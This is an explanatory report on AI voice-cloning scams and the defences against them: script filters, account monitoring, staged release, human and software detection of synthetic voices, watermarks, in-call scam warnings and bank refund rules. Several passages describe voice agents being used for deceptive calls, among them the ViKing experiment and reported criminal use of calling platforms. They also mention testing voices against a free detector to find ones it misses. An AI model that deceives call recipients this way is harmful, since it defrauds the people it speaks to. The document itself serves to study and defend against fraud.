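Software can scan a script before turning it into speech and refuse phrases that are common in scams. Consumer Reports also recommends this. When the UCLA students tested Speechify, it produced recordings of scam messages about an unpaid parcel fee, gift cards for the boss, a tax debt and a grandchild in jail. The result suggests that Speechify had no working filter for these well-known scams, but it doesn't show how well a good filter would work.

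Even a good filter would flag mostly honest scripts, because so few scripts are fraudulent. If a company received a million scripts a day and 100 were for scams, a filter that caught 90% of the scams and wrongly flagged 1% of everything else would flag 90 scams and about 10,000 honest scripts. These numbers are invented, but any filter for a rare offence has this problem. Refusing every flagged script would block novelists, staff trainers and banks that want to warn customers about fraud. Having people review the flagged scripts would cost money and delay honest work.

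The filter is also unlikely to flag a sentence such as "I'm calling about a payment on your account", which a bank might use every day. A voice agent may have no complete script to check, because the model produces its replies during the call. The company can check the agent's instructions beforehand, but it has to monitor the conversation to check the replies.

### Monitoring and bans

ElevenLabs says it looks for abuse with AI classifiers, human reviewers and its own investigations. It also takes reports from the public, bans serious or persistent offenders and refers crimes to the police. Monitoring can catch a customer who passed every check at sign-up. But it also means that someone may read or listen to honest customers' material, which is a privacy concern for a clinic whose agent talks to patients. ElevenLabs admits that its safeguards sometimes block honest users, who can appeal.

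A ban usually comes after at least some of the harm. A ban can stop a long campaign, but Kramer's calls were over in about an hour. Its effectiveness also depends on how well the company can recognise the same person opening another account.

Outsiders need figures to judge how well this works. In letters published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Maggie Hassan asked ElevenLabs and other voice companies how many users they had banned over scams and how they kept those users from returning. She also asked how many unauthorised clones they had detected before and after creation, and what share of attempts to copy a blocked voice they stopped in real time.

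ElevenLabs told Axios that it had "a comprehensive set of safeguards" (*Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers*, 2026). Lovo, Speechify and VEED did not immediately respond to Axios. None of the four appears to have published the figures since.

### Companies that sell calling agents

A company that supplies a complete voice agent is better placed to notice fraud, because it may have the agent's instructions, the list of phone numbers and recordings of the calls. ElevenLabs sells both voices and agents, and its *Prohibited Use Policy*, last updated on 9 October 2026, applies to both. The policy also binds people who use ElevenLabs' technology through a reseller or inside another company's product. Even a failed attempt to break the rules counts as a violation, and ElevenLabs may require prior approval or extra safeguards for risky uses.

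The policy also covers software that runs on a customer's own equipment. ElevenLabs can write that into a contract, but use there is presumably harder to monitor.

OpenAI, which sells the parts for a calling agent, has to enable outgoing calls for each organisation, so a new customer can't begin dialling without its approval. OpenAI hasn't said publicly how carefully it examines those requests.

No outside group seems to have tested agent platforms the way Consumer Reports tested voice-cloning services. The nearest evidence comes from experiments with other aims. The ViKing researchers completed 240 deceptive calls using services rented from companies including OpenAI and ElevenLabs, none of which stopped them. DirectDefense won its DEF CON contest with a commercial platform meant for customer support. The security firm EclecticIQ says, on thin evidence, that the ShinyHunters gang used Vapi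 and Bland. If it is right, those platforms' checks also failed to keep out real criminals.

Security companies use voice agents to test their clients' staff, and a recording of an authorised test would sound just like an attack. Better software won't remove this difficulty, so an agent platform that wants to allow such tests has to ask for the client's written permission and confirm it with the client.

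Limits on new accounts would be easier to apply. A limit of 50 conversations a day would barely affect a clinic that phones 40 patients a day. In the earlier cost example, where the agent made $2.20 per conversation, that limit would cap a scammer's profit at $110 a day per account until the platform had checked the business. It would remove most of the advantage of automating the calls, though it would not prevent a single well-chosen call to a finance department.

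### OpenAI's limited release

A developer can also withhold a model or release it in stages. In late 2022, OpenAI developed Voice Engine, which can imitate a speaker from a 15-second sample. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* explains that the company gave developers six preset voices, made with professional actors, in November 2023. In March 2024, the company announced that a small group of partners had been testing custom voices.

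OpenAI required its partners to get explicit consent from each speaker and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated. Partners could not let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI also added a watermark and monitored how the partners used the model. It argued that any wide release of such technology should include a list of blocked voices and a check that the speaker had knowingly taken part.

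OpenAI has since made custom voices available to developers who apply, while ChatGPT's voice mode still uses only presets. In March 2025, when Claburn reported on the Consumer Reports study for *The Register*, Microsoft was likewise keeping its VALL-E 2 model from public release because of the risk of impersonation.

Limited release probably prevented misuse of Voice Engine itself, since a few screened partners are much easier to supervise than millions of customers. But it also meant that other people who could have benefited had to wait or use another product. One early partner, Livox, makes communication software for people who can't speak and used the model to give them distinctive voices in several languages.

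It did much less to keep voice cloning from everyone else. ElevenLabs was already selling clones before OpenAI announced its preview. By 2026 anyone could download Qwen's model, which needs three seconds of audio instead of 15. OpenAI had hoped its preview would also give others time to prepare, and urged banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity. Giving others time is a reasonable aim, but one company can't control how much time they have when its competitors and the developers of free models are working on the same technology.

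### Free models, lax competitors and stock voices

None of these safeguards applies to someone who runs a downloaded model at home, because no company is there to close an account, ask for consent or read the script. Developers can't recall a model once people have copies, so stricter rules for future models would leave the current ones in circulation. Hassan's letter quotes researchers at the security company NCC Group, who found in September 2025 that real-time cloning was within reach of people with "even limited technical and financial means".

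Competition weakens the safeguards of companies that do have customers to check. Adding a consent phrase and an identity check makes a firm's product slower to use than a rival's, and the people it turns away can try the rival. Some firms have even advertised deception as a use. According to Claburn, the Consumer Reports study found that PlayHT and Speechify both suggested using their voices for pranks. Firms therefore need some outside incentive to be careful, and consumer groups want regulators to provide it. Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down* asks state attorneys general to investigate cloning companies under existing law. The FTC does not appear to have brought a case against a cloning company over weak consent checks.

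Consent checks and blocked voices also don't stop scams that use a stock voice instead of a clone, as ViKing did. ElevenLabs alone offers thousands of stock voices. Only identity checks, script filters and monitoring could catch these calls, and outsiders have tested those safeguards much less than consent checks.

### Does it help to make misuse harder?

Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports study, acknowledged to Claburn that freely available models complicate matters, but thought it was still worth pressing American companies to do better. Her position makes sense if many offenders use whatever is easiest. A skilled gang can set up its own model, but a prankster, an angry former employee or a small-time fraudster may give up if the first few websites block them.

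The documented cases give this some support, since hosted services evidently attract people who could do without them. Carpenter, a street magician, used a commercial service, and the people who shared celebrity imitations on 4chan had used ElevenLabs while cloning was free. Even the ViKing researchers, who had the skill to assemble an agent themselves, rented every major part of it.

Safeguards at those companies would have affected these people, but might not have made them give up. Carpenter might have tried another service, and several of those in the 2025 study would have required him only to tick a box. Criminals can also sell one another convenient tools, such as the $4,000 ATHR kit. The benefit therefore depends on how many suppliers take part. One careful company mostly protects its own reputation, but a rule that bound all the well-known suppliers would leave a casual offender with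 harder options.

Nobody has published a measurement of how many offenders give up. A large voice company could measure this by requiring a consent phrase from a random half of its new customers and comparing confirmed cases of abuse in the two groups. It would also need to share reports with its competitors to see how many of the people it refused had cloned the same voice elsewhere.

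## Can people or software recognise a synthetic voice on a call?

People are only somewhat better than chance at telling a synthetic voice from a real one. The best software hardly ever makes a mistake on clean recordings, but detectors do worse on phone calls, and because most callers are human, even a low false-alarm rate would flag many real people. A perfect detector still couldn't identify fraud by itself, since legitimate calls, such as a clinic's appointment reminders, can also use synthetic voices.

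### What listeners can hear

The largest listening test so far is an online game in which people play a clip as often as they like and then decide whether it is real or fake. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports 35,532 judgments from 1,768 players, covering 138 speech generators, and compares them with those from a similar game in 2021. Players correctly identified 71.2% of the fakes, about the same as in 2021 (72.9%), but only 64.1% of the genuine clips, down from 72.7%.

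Listeners were worse at telling synthetic speech from real speech in a 2026 game than in a 2021 one. On d′, a standard measure of this ability on which guessing scores 0, the published averages work out at about 1.2 for 2021 and 0.9 for 2026. Müller and Choong conclude that people hear the flaws in synthetic speech as well as before but have come to distrust real speech. The results don't quite support this, because listeners who had only become more suspicious would have caught more fakes, and these listeners didn't. Part of the drop in d′ may be due to the recordings, because two of the three collections of real speech in the 2026 game came out after the 2021 game.

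The fakes that a scammer would be most likely to use were the hardest to spot. Players recognised 61.3% of clips from commercial services and 65.9% of those from models that generate speech much as a language model generates text, compared with 75.4% for an older design. Practice seems to have helped a little, as accuracy was 67% in the first five rounds and 71% among people who had played more than 15, although weaker players may have given up sooner. Players also learned the right answer after every clip, which doesn't happen on a phone call. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic speech but did not improve their judgments.

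Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, also tested whether listeners mistake a clone for the person it copies. They cloned 220 speakers with ElevenLabs and played pairs of clips to 304 listeners. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners thought they were hearing one person about 80% of the time. They rarely made that mistake with two real people whose voices were similar. Another 300 listeners heard single clips and correctly identified 60.8% of the clones as fake and 67.4% of the real voices as real. They did better with longer clips, but someone who hears only a few sobbed words on a call doesn't have that advantage.

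Clones fooled listeners less often in a newer and larger experiment. For *VIPBench*, Tang (2026) had 1,290 listeners compare recordings of 100 public figures. In 41% of responses, listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be different people, about twice the rate that Barrington and colleagues found. The difference may be because some listeners knew the famous voices or because the cloning software was worse.

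None of these experiments used the voices of listeners' own relatives. People should find it easier to spot a clone of a voice they know well, but harder if they are panicking. Deborah Del Mastro knew her daughter's voice well, but the voice she heard was crying, and a man had already told her it was her daughter's.

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used scripts closer to those of a scam call, about bank fraud, unpaid tax and prizes. The 22 participants heard 16 clips, half of them synthetic, and were right only 37.5% of the time. They relied on pauses, "ums" and emotion, but the researchers had written the same hesitations into the scripts for both the AI and the human readers. Guessing would give about 50%, so the lower score suggests that listeners tended to mistake synthetic voices for human ones and human voices for synthetic ones. But the study used only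 two synthetic voices and two human readers, so the score may simply reflect how stilted those two people sounded.

A conversation gives people more clues that a voice is synthetic than a clip does. The ViKing agent, for example, had slow replies and interruptions, though newer agents have fewer of these problems.

### Why most suspicions would be wrong

Nobody knows what share of calls use a synthetic voice, but suppose it is 1 in 100, and that people judge callers as well as the players in the 2026 game judged clips. Of 10,000 calls, 100 would be synthetic and 9,900 human. Listeners would suspect 71 of the synthetic voices, but they would also suspect 35.9% of the human ones, which is 3,554 calls. About 2% of their suspicions (71 of 3,625) would be right.

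The players knew that they were looking for fakes, and half the clips were fake. On ordinary calls, people don't suspect a third of their callers. A more trusting listener makes fewer false accusations but also misses more synthetic voices. Under the standard model behind d′, someone with the same ability who suspected only 5% of human callers would catch about 23% of synthetic ones, and more than 95% of their suspicions would still be wrong. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, a 2025 study, found that listeners leaned towards calling clones human.

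Even if people are fairly good at recognising synthetic voices, someone who hangs up on every doubtful voice will hang up on some legitimate callers, such as a hospital, and perhaps on a relative who is really in trouble.

### How a detector works

To build a software detector, a developer trains a neural network on thousands of voice clips labelled as real or synthetic. The network then scores each new clip, and the program flags the clip if its score is above a threshold the operator has chosen.

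Sun and colleagues describe two kinds of clue in their survey, one of which is in the signal itself. Many speech generators end with a vocoder, the component that produces the final sound wave and leaves faint, regular traces in it. A detector can find these traces quickly without knowing what the speaker said, but compression, noise or re-recording can hide them.

Other clues come from how the mouth and throat produce speech. For example, a consonant slightly changes the pitch of the vowel after it. In an experiment that Sun and colleagues describe, speech generators reproduced this effect in common words but not in rare ones. Such mistakes are harder for a generator to avoid, but a detector usually needs an accurate transcript to find them and does worse with short or noisy clips.

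Researchers usually rate a detector by its equal error rate. Raising the detector's threshold for calling a voice fake makes it miss more fakes, and lowering the threshold makes it flag more real speech. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where both mistakes are equally common. At an equal error rate of 5%, a detector misses 5% of fakes and flags 5% of real speech.

The measure is convenient for comparing detectors, but a phone company would be unwise to use that threshold. If 1 call in 100 were synthetic, a detector with a 5% error rate each way would flag 95 synthetic calls and 495 real ones in every 10,000 calls. Most companies would accept more missed fakes in return for fewer false alarms.

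### Near-perfect scores on clean recordings

Companies that sell detectors often advertise about 99% accuracy on their own test recordings. One of them, Resemble AI, points out in *Audio deepfake detection benchmark results* that the company may know the test data in advance. Podonos, which evaluates voice AI, started an independent comparison in May 2026. According to its *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, every detector gets the same 4,524 English clips, and only Podonos has the answers.

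By 29 October the comparison covered 28 detectors. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026) report in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* that two versions of their company's detector, ARCAS, tied for first place with three errors each, an accuracy of 99.93%. The field improved quickly between May and October, as the number of detectors exceeding 95% accuracy rose from two to 13 and the leader's error rate fell from 1.95% to 0.07%.

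Other detectors did much worse at the thresholds their makers had set. Hive missed 30.5% of the fakes, and Reality Defender wrongly flagged 53.7% of the real speech as fake. Of 11 publicly downloadable detectors, nine, including one that labelled every clip fake, scored between 48% and 63%, where guessing would give 50%.

There are reasons to be cautious about the impressive top scores. The real speech comes from three public collections, so detectors may have been trained on some of the same recordings. Most companies also run the test themselves, send in their answers, and see the result before deciding whether to publish it. More importantly for phone fraud, the published results are for clean audio. Podonos has released versions of the clips that imitate landline and mobile calls, but no results for them.

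### New voices, phone lines and short clips

A detector learns to spot the mistakes that existing generators make, so it can fail on a new generator that doesn't make them. Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz (2025), in *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize*, examined results for more than 160 sets of synthetic speech. The best of three research detectors made few errors on generators from 2019 and 2021, but many more on those from 2024. It made the most errors when the real speech in the test came from meetings, interviews and social media, which sound more like phone calls than audiobooks do.

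They argue that collecting more data cannot close the gap, because the combinations of conditions multiply. In an invented example, 10 kinds of phone, 10 kinds of background, 5 ways of compressing the sound and 20 generators make 10,000 combinations. One more generator adds 500, and a fraudster needs to find only one combination that the detector handles badly.

The Podonos results suggest that this is too pessimistic about new generators, since several commercial detectors now recognise current voices very well. They don't address the argument about other conditions. *RADAR Challenge 2026* (Luong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested that more directly, giving competing teams 102,726 clips in English and several Asian languages, many with added noise, music, echo or compression. The best equal error rate was 5.10%, while an older public detector that the organisers ran for comparison scored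 42.6%. The practice-round leader's error rate rose from 1.27% to 5.67% on the new material, but the winner's rose only from 4.63% to 5.10%, so a detector can be made fairly robust.

Phone calls remove some of the evidence that a voice is synthetic. A traditional line carries only frequencies of roughly 300 to 3,400 hertz, so any flaws above that range are lost, and compression alters what is left. In *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026) found that the equal error rate of a simple detector using 36 acoustic measurements rose from 9.5% to 23.5% when the compression differed from that in its training data. A version using only four measurements of the lowest resonance of the speaker's vocal tract started with a higher error rate, 17.0%, but rose only to 22.9%.

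More capable detectors lose less accuracy on phone calls, though they still seem to lose some. *SENTRY (2026)*, a paper on a real-time detector, reports an equal error rate of 1.25% on full-quality audio and 5.05% through a simulated phone line. The two tests used different speakers and voice generators, so the phone line may not explain the whole difference.

Audio processing can also make detectors mistake a human voice for a synthetic one. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, found that two of the newer AI-based compression methods, at low data rates, mainly caused detectors to mislabel genuine speech. In *AUDDT* (2025), a detector labelled 82% of real recordings fake after software cleaned up the sound. A caller who uses noise removal on a busy street could set off the same false alarm.

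The most realistic test comes from Microsoft. In *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues, 2025), 80 people acted out honest and fraudulent calls to a bank's call centre. For the fraudulent calls, they either fed a synthetic voice straight into the phone or played it through a loudspeaker. When set to wrongly flag 1% of real speech, one detector caught 88.2% of the voices fed in directly and 76.3% of those played through a loudspeaker, where the room adds distortion.

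Realistic training data helped a great deal. When Delgado and colleagues trained their detectors partly on fakes that had already been through a phone call, a model about one ninetieth the size of the first caught 89.4% of the directly fed voices. Detectors have probably improved since this test in 2025, but voice generators have improved too. One detector that scored 95.8% in the Podonos comparison is free to download, so a fraudster could try different voices against it and use one it misses.

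Short clips are also a problem because they contain less evidence. Reality Defender did not assess clips shorter than 1.5 seconds, and it rejected 17.2% of the Podonos set overall. A kidnapper who plays one brief scream and then does the talking himself may give a detector very little synthetic audio to analyse.

### How often would a detector's warning be right?

The table applies the earlier calculation to software, again with 100 synthetic voices in 10,000 calls. The Podonos figures are optimistic because they are based on the assumption that a detector would do as well on the phone as on clean clips.

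| Judge | Synthetic voices flagged | Human voices flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players in Müller and Choong's game | 71.2% | 35.9% | 71 | 3,554 | 2% |
| Pindrop (Podonos) | 96.3% | 6.2% | 96 | 614 | 14% |
| Delgado and colleagues' detector, loudspeaker | 76.3% | 1% | 76 | 99 | 44% |
| The same detector, voice fed in directly | 88.2% | 1% | 88 | 99 | 47% |
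| ARCAS (Podonos) | about 100% | 0.1% | 100 | 10 | 91% |

False alarms matter much more here than missed fakes. In this table, Pindrop's detector catches more synthetic voices than Microsoft's, but a much smaller share of its flags are correct. That share also depends on how common synthetic voices are. If only 1 call in 1,000 used one, it would fall from 47% to 8% for Microsoft's detector, and from 91% to about 50% for ARCAS.

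A synthetic-voice warning that is right half the time can still be useful if the response barely inconveniences genuine callers. For example, a bank clerk can ask another security question. Cutting off the call would be a bad response, since half the people cut off would be genuine customers.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a faint signal that a voice company adds to its synthetic speech so that software can later recognise the speech as synthetic. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI (2025)* describes AudioSeal, in which one neural network adds the signal to finished speech and another checks for it moment by moment. The signal can also carry a number that identifies which model made the speech. With 1,000 possible models, AudioSeal nearly always identified the right one.

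Other methods add the mark while the model is still generating. Many speech models build sound from tokens, short codes that each describe a fraction of a second. Lee, Jeong and Liu (2026), in *Tokens Change, Structure Endures*, explain how to hide a pattern in the choice of tokens:

1. A secret key assigns a plus or a minus to each moment of the speech.
2. When the sign is plus, the software makes the model slightly more likely to choose tokens from one part of its vocabulary. When it is minus, the software favours another part.
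3. To check a recording, a detector converts the sound back into tokens and gives each a score, s, which is positive or negative depending on the kind of token.
4. The detector multiplies each score by the key's sign for that moment, b (+1 or −1), and calculates Z = Σbs / √Σs².

In unmarked speech the scores are unrelated to the key, so Z averages 0, with a standard deviation of about 1. In marked speech the scores tend to agree with the key, and Z grows with the square root of the recording's length. Four times as much speech only doubles the signal, so watermarks too are harder to detect in short clips.

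A watermark can largely avoid the false alarms common in other detectors. If the software expects a particular 20-bit code, random bits will match it about once in a million tries. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) used a false-alarm limit of that size in its tests.

Whether the mark survives a phone call depends on the watermarking method. Kazempourradi and colleagues reduced marked audio to the 8 kHz sampling rate of a traditional phone line and converted it back. The basic version of AudioSeal was almost unaffected, but the streaming version did no better than chance. The streaming result matters more for live voice agents, which have to mark their speech while talking. *Ultrasound Watermark (2026)* reports that its mark, designed for calls, largely survived G.711, the standard compression on landlines, but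 faded under stronger compression.

Someone trying to remove a watermark can alter the audio in more ways than a phone call does. Lee and colleagues passed watermarked speech through an AI-based compression system eight times. Their own watermark was still detectable in 80.7% of clips, but an earlier one was detectable in only 8.3%. *SoK (2025)*, a survey of audio watermarks, found none that withstood every kind of distortion it tested.

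The larger limitation is that a watermark works only if whoever generates the speech adds it. A phone company that finds one has good evidence that the voice is synthetic, but finding none doesn't show that the caller is human. The caller may be using a model that adds no watermark, or adds one that the company has no key to read. Someone who runs a free model at home can skip the marking step.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required many companies to mark synthetic audio since 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December, so it is too early to know how well companies comply. The Act requires the mark to be robust only "as far as technically feasible". It does not specify a method or require the mark to survive a phone line.

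The mark would be most useful after a fraud, when investigators could use it to trace a recorded voice to the company that generated it, much as they use a call's signature to trace the call to a phone company.

*CallShield* instead uses a watermark to let genuine callers prove who they are. The watermark fits within the narrow frequency range of a phone line, and in simulations the software recovered more than 91% of the watermark's bits under several kinds of heavy distortion. This approach doesn't require criminals to cooperate, but people could treat an unmarked call as suspicious only once most honest callers had adopted the system.

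### When a synthetic voice is normal

The value of a detector also depends on how many honest callers use synthetic voices, and that number will probably grow. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 calls, 500 come from lawful voice agents and 5 from fraudsters using synthetic voices. Even a perfect detector of synthetic voices would flag all 505 calls, and only about 1% of those would be fraudulent.

The same detector would not flag scammers who speak in their own voices. It might also miss most of a call like the one to Del Mastro, in which a man gave the orders. A "human voice" label could help him if people took it as a sign that the call was safe.

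A detector cannot distinguish a scammer's imitation of a grandchild from a call home by the young patient whose lost voice doctors recreated, because both voices are cloned. The calls differ in whether the speaker is who they claim to be and in what they want, so some companies are building software that assesses what a caller says instead of how the voice sounds.

A synthetic voice is stronger evidence of fraud when the caller claims to be a particular person. The clinic's agent has no reason to hide that it is a machine, but a bank customer who phones to move their savings would normally speak in their own voice. A bank could therefore make further checks when it is warned that a voice may be synthetic, and use a different procedure for customers who have told it that they use a synthetic voice. A phone company usually can't make this distinction because it doesn't know who the caller claims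 to be.

Detector makers reply that their products are now accurate, fast and cheap enough to check every call. Selvarajan and colleagues say that the smaller version of the ARCAS detector takes 89 milliseconds to judge a clip averaging almost five seconds, so a company could screen all its calls instead of a sample. In *Independently benchmarked as the leader in accuracy and cost efficiency*, Sennhauser makes a similar case for Aurigin AI's detector, which he says can run throughout a call.

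Checking a call continuously is a good answer to the old complaint that detection was too slow for live calls, but it gives the software more chances to make a mistake. A three-minute call contains 36 five-second clips. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of human clips, its errors were independent and one flag was enough to raise an alarm, about 3.5% of human callers would set it off. At the 2.4% false-alarm rate that Aurigin's detector had in the October comparison, 58% would. A sensible system would combine the evidence from the whole call before warning anyone, but the warning would come later, perhaps after the victim had read out a security code.

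The makers' reply also doesn't address lawful synthetic voices. Berisha and colleagues suggest using detectors as one signal among several, which can prompt a further check but should not alone decide whether a payment goes through. This suits a bank's call centre better than a filter for the whole phone network, because the bank has other information about the caller and can ask for more.

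## What protects a person who has already answered?

The best-tested protection for someone who is already talking to a scammer is a bank with a reason to stop the payment. Britain began requiring banks to refund most victims in October 2024, and the value of these scams then fell by about a fifth. Phones can now warn people during a call, and families can agree on a code word, but there is less evidence for either. All three protections can work even if the voice is perfect and the caller ID looks right.

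### Screening and warnings on the phone

Call screening happens before the owner speaks to the caller. Since September 2025, iPhones have been able to ask an unknown caller for a name and a reason for calling, and show the answer as text. Google's Pixel phones have had a similar assistant since 2018. Screening works well against a recording, which can't answer the question, and it takes up a human scammer's time. But a voice agent can say that it is calling from the bank's fraud department.

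Some phones can also warn of a scam during the call. Software transcribes the conversation, and a model checks the text for patterns common in scams, such as a claim of authority and an urgent threat followed by a request for a code or a money transfer. Google began testing such a feature, Scam Detection, on Pixel phones in November 2024. The phone's owner has to turn it on, and it beeps to let the other person know it is running. It does not run on calls from saved contacts, so a scammer who spoofed a relative's saved number could presumably avoid it.

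Google says the analysis runs on the phone and that it keeps no audio or transcript. This addresses the worry that a company will store people's calls, but other privacy objections remain. When Google previewed the feature in May 2024, Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, warned that a phone able to check calls for scams could later check them for signs that someone was seeking an abortion. The other person on the call also hasn't chosen to have software analyse it.

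Some detectors may need a larger model on a company's server, which makes privacy harder to protect. *One Size Fits All?* (2025) proposes an adjustable tool that removes private details before the detector runs. Removing too much could hide evidence of fraud, because a request for an account number is both private and suspicious.

### How well can software recognise a scam?

Shen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment*, gave five language models the transcripts of Chinese phone calls one turn at a time. After each turn, each model had to label the call "fraud" or "safe". On real calls taken from video sites such as YouTube, the models were right 97% to 100% of the time.

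The models did worse on invented calls, in which even the honest conversations contained suspicious words. They still caught nearly all the scams, but for four of the five models, 23% to 30% of the alarms were false. The published scores imply that one of them, Baidu's ERNIE, flagged about 41% of the honest calls. In one example, a model raised the alarm when an airline agent mentioned the "payment" for changing a flight.

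The invented calls are probably the better guide to false alarms, because a genuine call from a bank's fraud team also involves identity checks, money and urgency. People who get too many false warnings may switch the feature off.

Letting the models answer "uncertain" helped. ERNIE's false alarms fell to about 16% of honest calls, but it caught 94% of the scams instead of all of them. Some warnings also came later. In a call from a fake police officer, the original method raised the alarm at the sixth utterance and the more cautious one at the tenth, when the caller asked for identity card details.

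Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but warning earlier would still mean relying on weaker evidence. *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (2026) tested a detector that works from the sound of the call. The detector made useful predictions before calls ended, but the researchers did not measure how soon after the fraud began it made them. It ran faster than real time on server hardware, but it may not do so on a phone.

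### Do people act on a warning?

Shen and colleagues tested no users, despite their paper's title. *SCRIPTMIND* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 98 people, who heard and read a simulated call from a fake prosecutor. One group got no warning, and another got a single warning when the caller asked about their finances. For the third group, a language model predicted at each stage what the scammer would say next.

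Participants rated how suspicious they were at five stages. The three groups did not differ significantly until the request for financial information.

| Average suspicion | No warning | One warning | Predictions at each stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller asks for financial information | 5.23 | 6.00 | 6.27 |
| Caller announces a summons | 4.43 | 5.63 | 5.73 |

A single well-timed warning did almost as well as the predictions, which Kim and colleagues present as the most effective approach. The warning also seems to have kept people suspicious when the caller moved on to the summons, whereas suspicion fell by 0.8 points in the group without warnings.

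These results don't show that a warning would stop a payment. The researchers had told participants that the caller might be a scammer, and nobody could lose money. A suspicious person may also still obey the caller. A scammer can even prepare the victim for the warning, for example by saying that the phone will flag the call because the investigation is secret.

### Calling back and safe words

A person who has already answered can hang up and dial the number on their bank card. A scammer can control everything about an incoming call, including the displayed number, but normally can't control who answers that second call. This defense works equally well against a human caller, a cloned voice or an autonomous agent. The number has to come from somewhere the victim already trusts, because criminals who use the ATHR kit put their own number in the email that prompts the call.

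A family safe word works on a similar principle, because a clone copies someone's voice but not what that person knows. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing professor who studies voice and persuasion, recommends one in Arshad's article on the Del Mastro case. She says people lower their defences when a voice resembles one they know.

Both habits are harder to use under stress. Deborah Del Mastro's caller told her not to speak, asked whether anyone was with her and ordered her to leave the house at once. The sobbing voice cut off after a few words, so she had little chance to ask it for a code word. Del Mastro phoned her daughter only when the daughter did not appear at the promised meeting place. Calling at the start would probably have saved the money, but a mother who believes a cartel is listening may be too frightened to call.

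Hyun's recommendation does not come from a trial. The ViKing experiment offers some indirect support for checking through another channel, because the agent gave up when participants suggested a colleague or an email. But those participants were acting as secretaries and were not hearing from a frightened relative.

A fair trial would teach a random half of its volunteers to call back, then phone everyone months later with a simulated bank scam. Singapore already runs a National Simulated Scams Exercise for public education. If the organisers recorded who hung up and called the real organisation, they could find out whether people remember the advice when they need it.

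Banks can also make their calls easier to verify. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026), major retail banks there now send a notification through their app when they phone a customer. Someone who gets a call from "the bank" without a notification has good reason to hang up. Customers still have to check the app, and the notifications don't help when a caller claims to be a grandchild.

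### Stopping the payment

British banks use a check called Confirmation of Payee, which compares the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account. It should catch a scammer who claims that a stranger's account belongs to the tax office. It is less useful if the scammer gives the stranger's real name and says that person is an official, or tells the victim to ignore the mismatch.

A delay gives the victim time to calm down and talk to someone. Singapore's phishing rules require banks to block suspicious transfers or hold them for 24 hours when an account is being drained quickly, which means that more than half of a balance of at least S$50,000 leaves within a day (Tham, 2024, *Banks and telcos to be accountable to victims of scams*). The threshold avoids delaying most everyday payments, but it also misses most scams, since the median loss in Singapore in the first half of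 2026 was S$1,350.

Banks can look for less obvious signs, such as a payment that is unusual for that customer or an account that suddenly starts receiving money from strangers. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which Britain's payments regulator commissioned, reports that some banks have moved from fixed limits to this kind of profiling. Their specialist staff also phone customers to try to "break the spell".

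Stopping the money before it leaves is much better than trying to recover it. In Britain, the victims' banks recovered only 16% of the value of the scams that qualified for a refund. Singapore wants its banks to spot suspicious payments together, and its central bank will begin studying a shared AI system in early 2027 (Zaidi, 2026, *Singapore working towards industry-wide AI system to detect scams across banks*).

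### Who pays in Britain, Australia and Singapore

A bank that loses nothing when a customer pays a scammer has less reason to pay for these checks. Britain, Australia and Singapore have chosen different ways to change that.

| | Britain | Australia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | October 2024 | Most duties on 31 March 2027 | 16 December 2024 |
| Who pays | The sending and receiving payment firms, half each | Banks, phone companies or digital platforms, under rules still in draft | The bank if it failed in a duty, otherwise the phone company if it did, otherwise nobody |
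| Up to | £85,000 a claim, minus an optional excess of up to £100 | Proposed automatic refund of losses below A$3,000 | The full loss |
| Not covered | International payments, cryptocurrency exchanges, careless customers | Not settled | Passwords given away over the phone, and payments the victim intended to make |
| Losses since | About 21% lower than in 2023 | Too early to say | 17.9% lower in early 2026 than a year before |

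Britain's rule covers "authorised push payment" (APP) scams, in which the victim is tricked into sending the money. It protects individuals, very small businesses and charities. Firms can refuse to reimburse customers who did not take enough care, but not if a vulnerability made it hard for them to protect themselves. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026) reports that victims got back £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in qualifying scams between October 2024 and March 2026. Frontier Economics puts the share at 65% when scams outside the rule are included, up from 54% before the rule.

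Singapore's rules are much narrower. IMDA's *Understanding the Proposed Shared Responsibility Framework (SRF)* sets out the order of payment and the kind of scam covered, in which a victim follows a link in a message and types their bank login into a fake website. MariBank's summary of the final rules confirms that the scammer must use a digital messaging platform. The proposal excludes people who give their details to a scammer by phone, according to a note by the law firm A&O Shearman. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2024) reports that the phone companies' duties concern only text messages.

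Singapore's scheme doesn't cover transfers that victims make themselves, even if a voice agent talks them into it. That excludes most scams nationally, since victims made the transfers themselves in 80.8% of the cases reported in the first half of 2026. Losses fell to S$410.6 million, but the scheme can't explain most of the decline. The police credit several measures, including orders to Apple, Google and Meta to combat impersonation.

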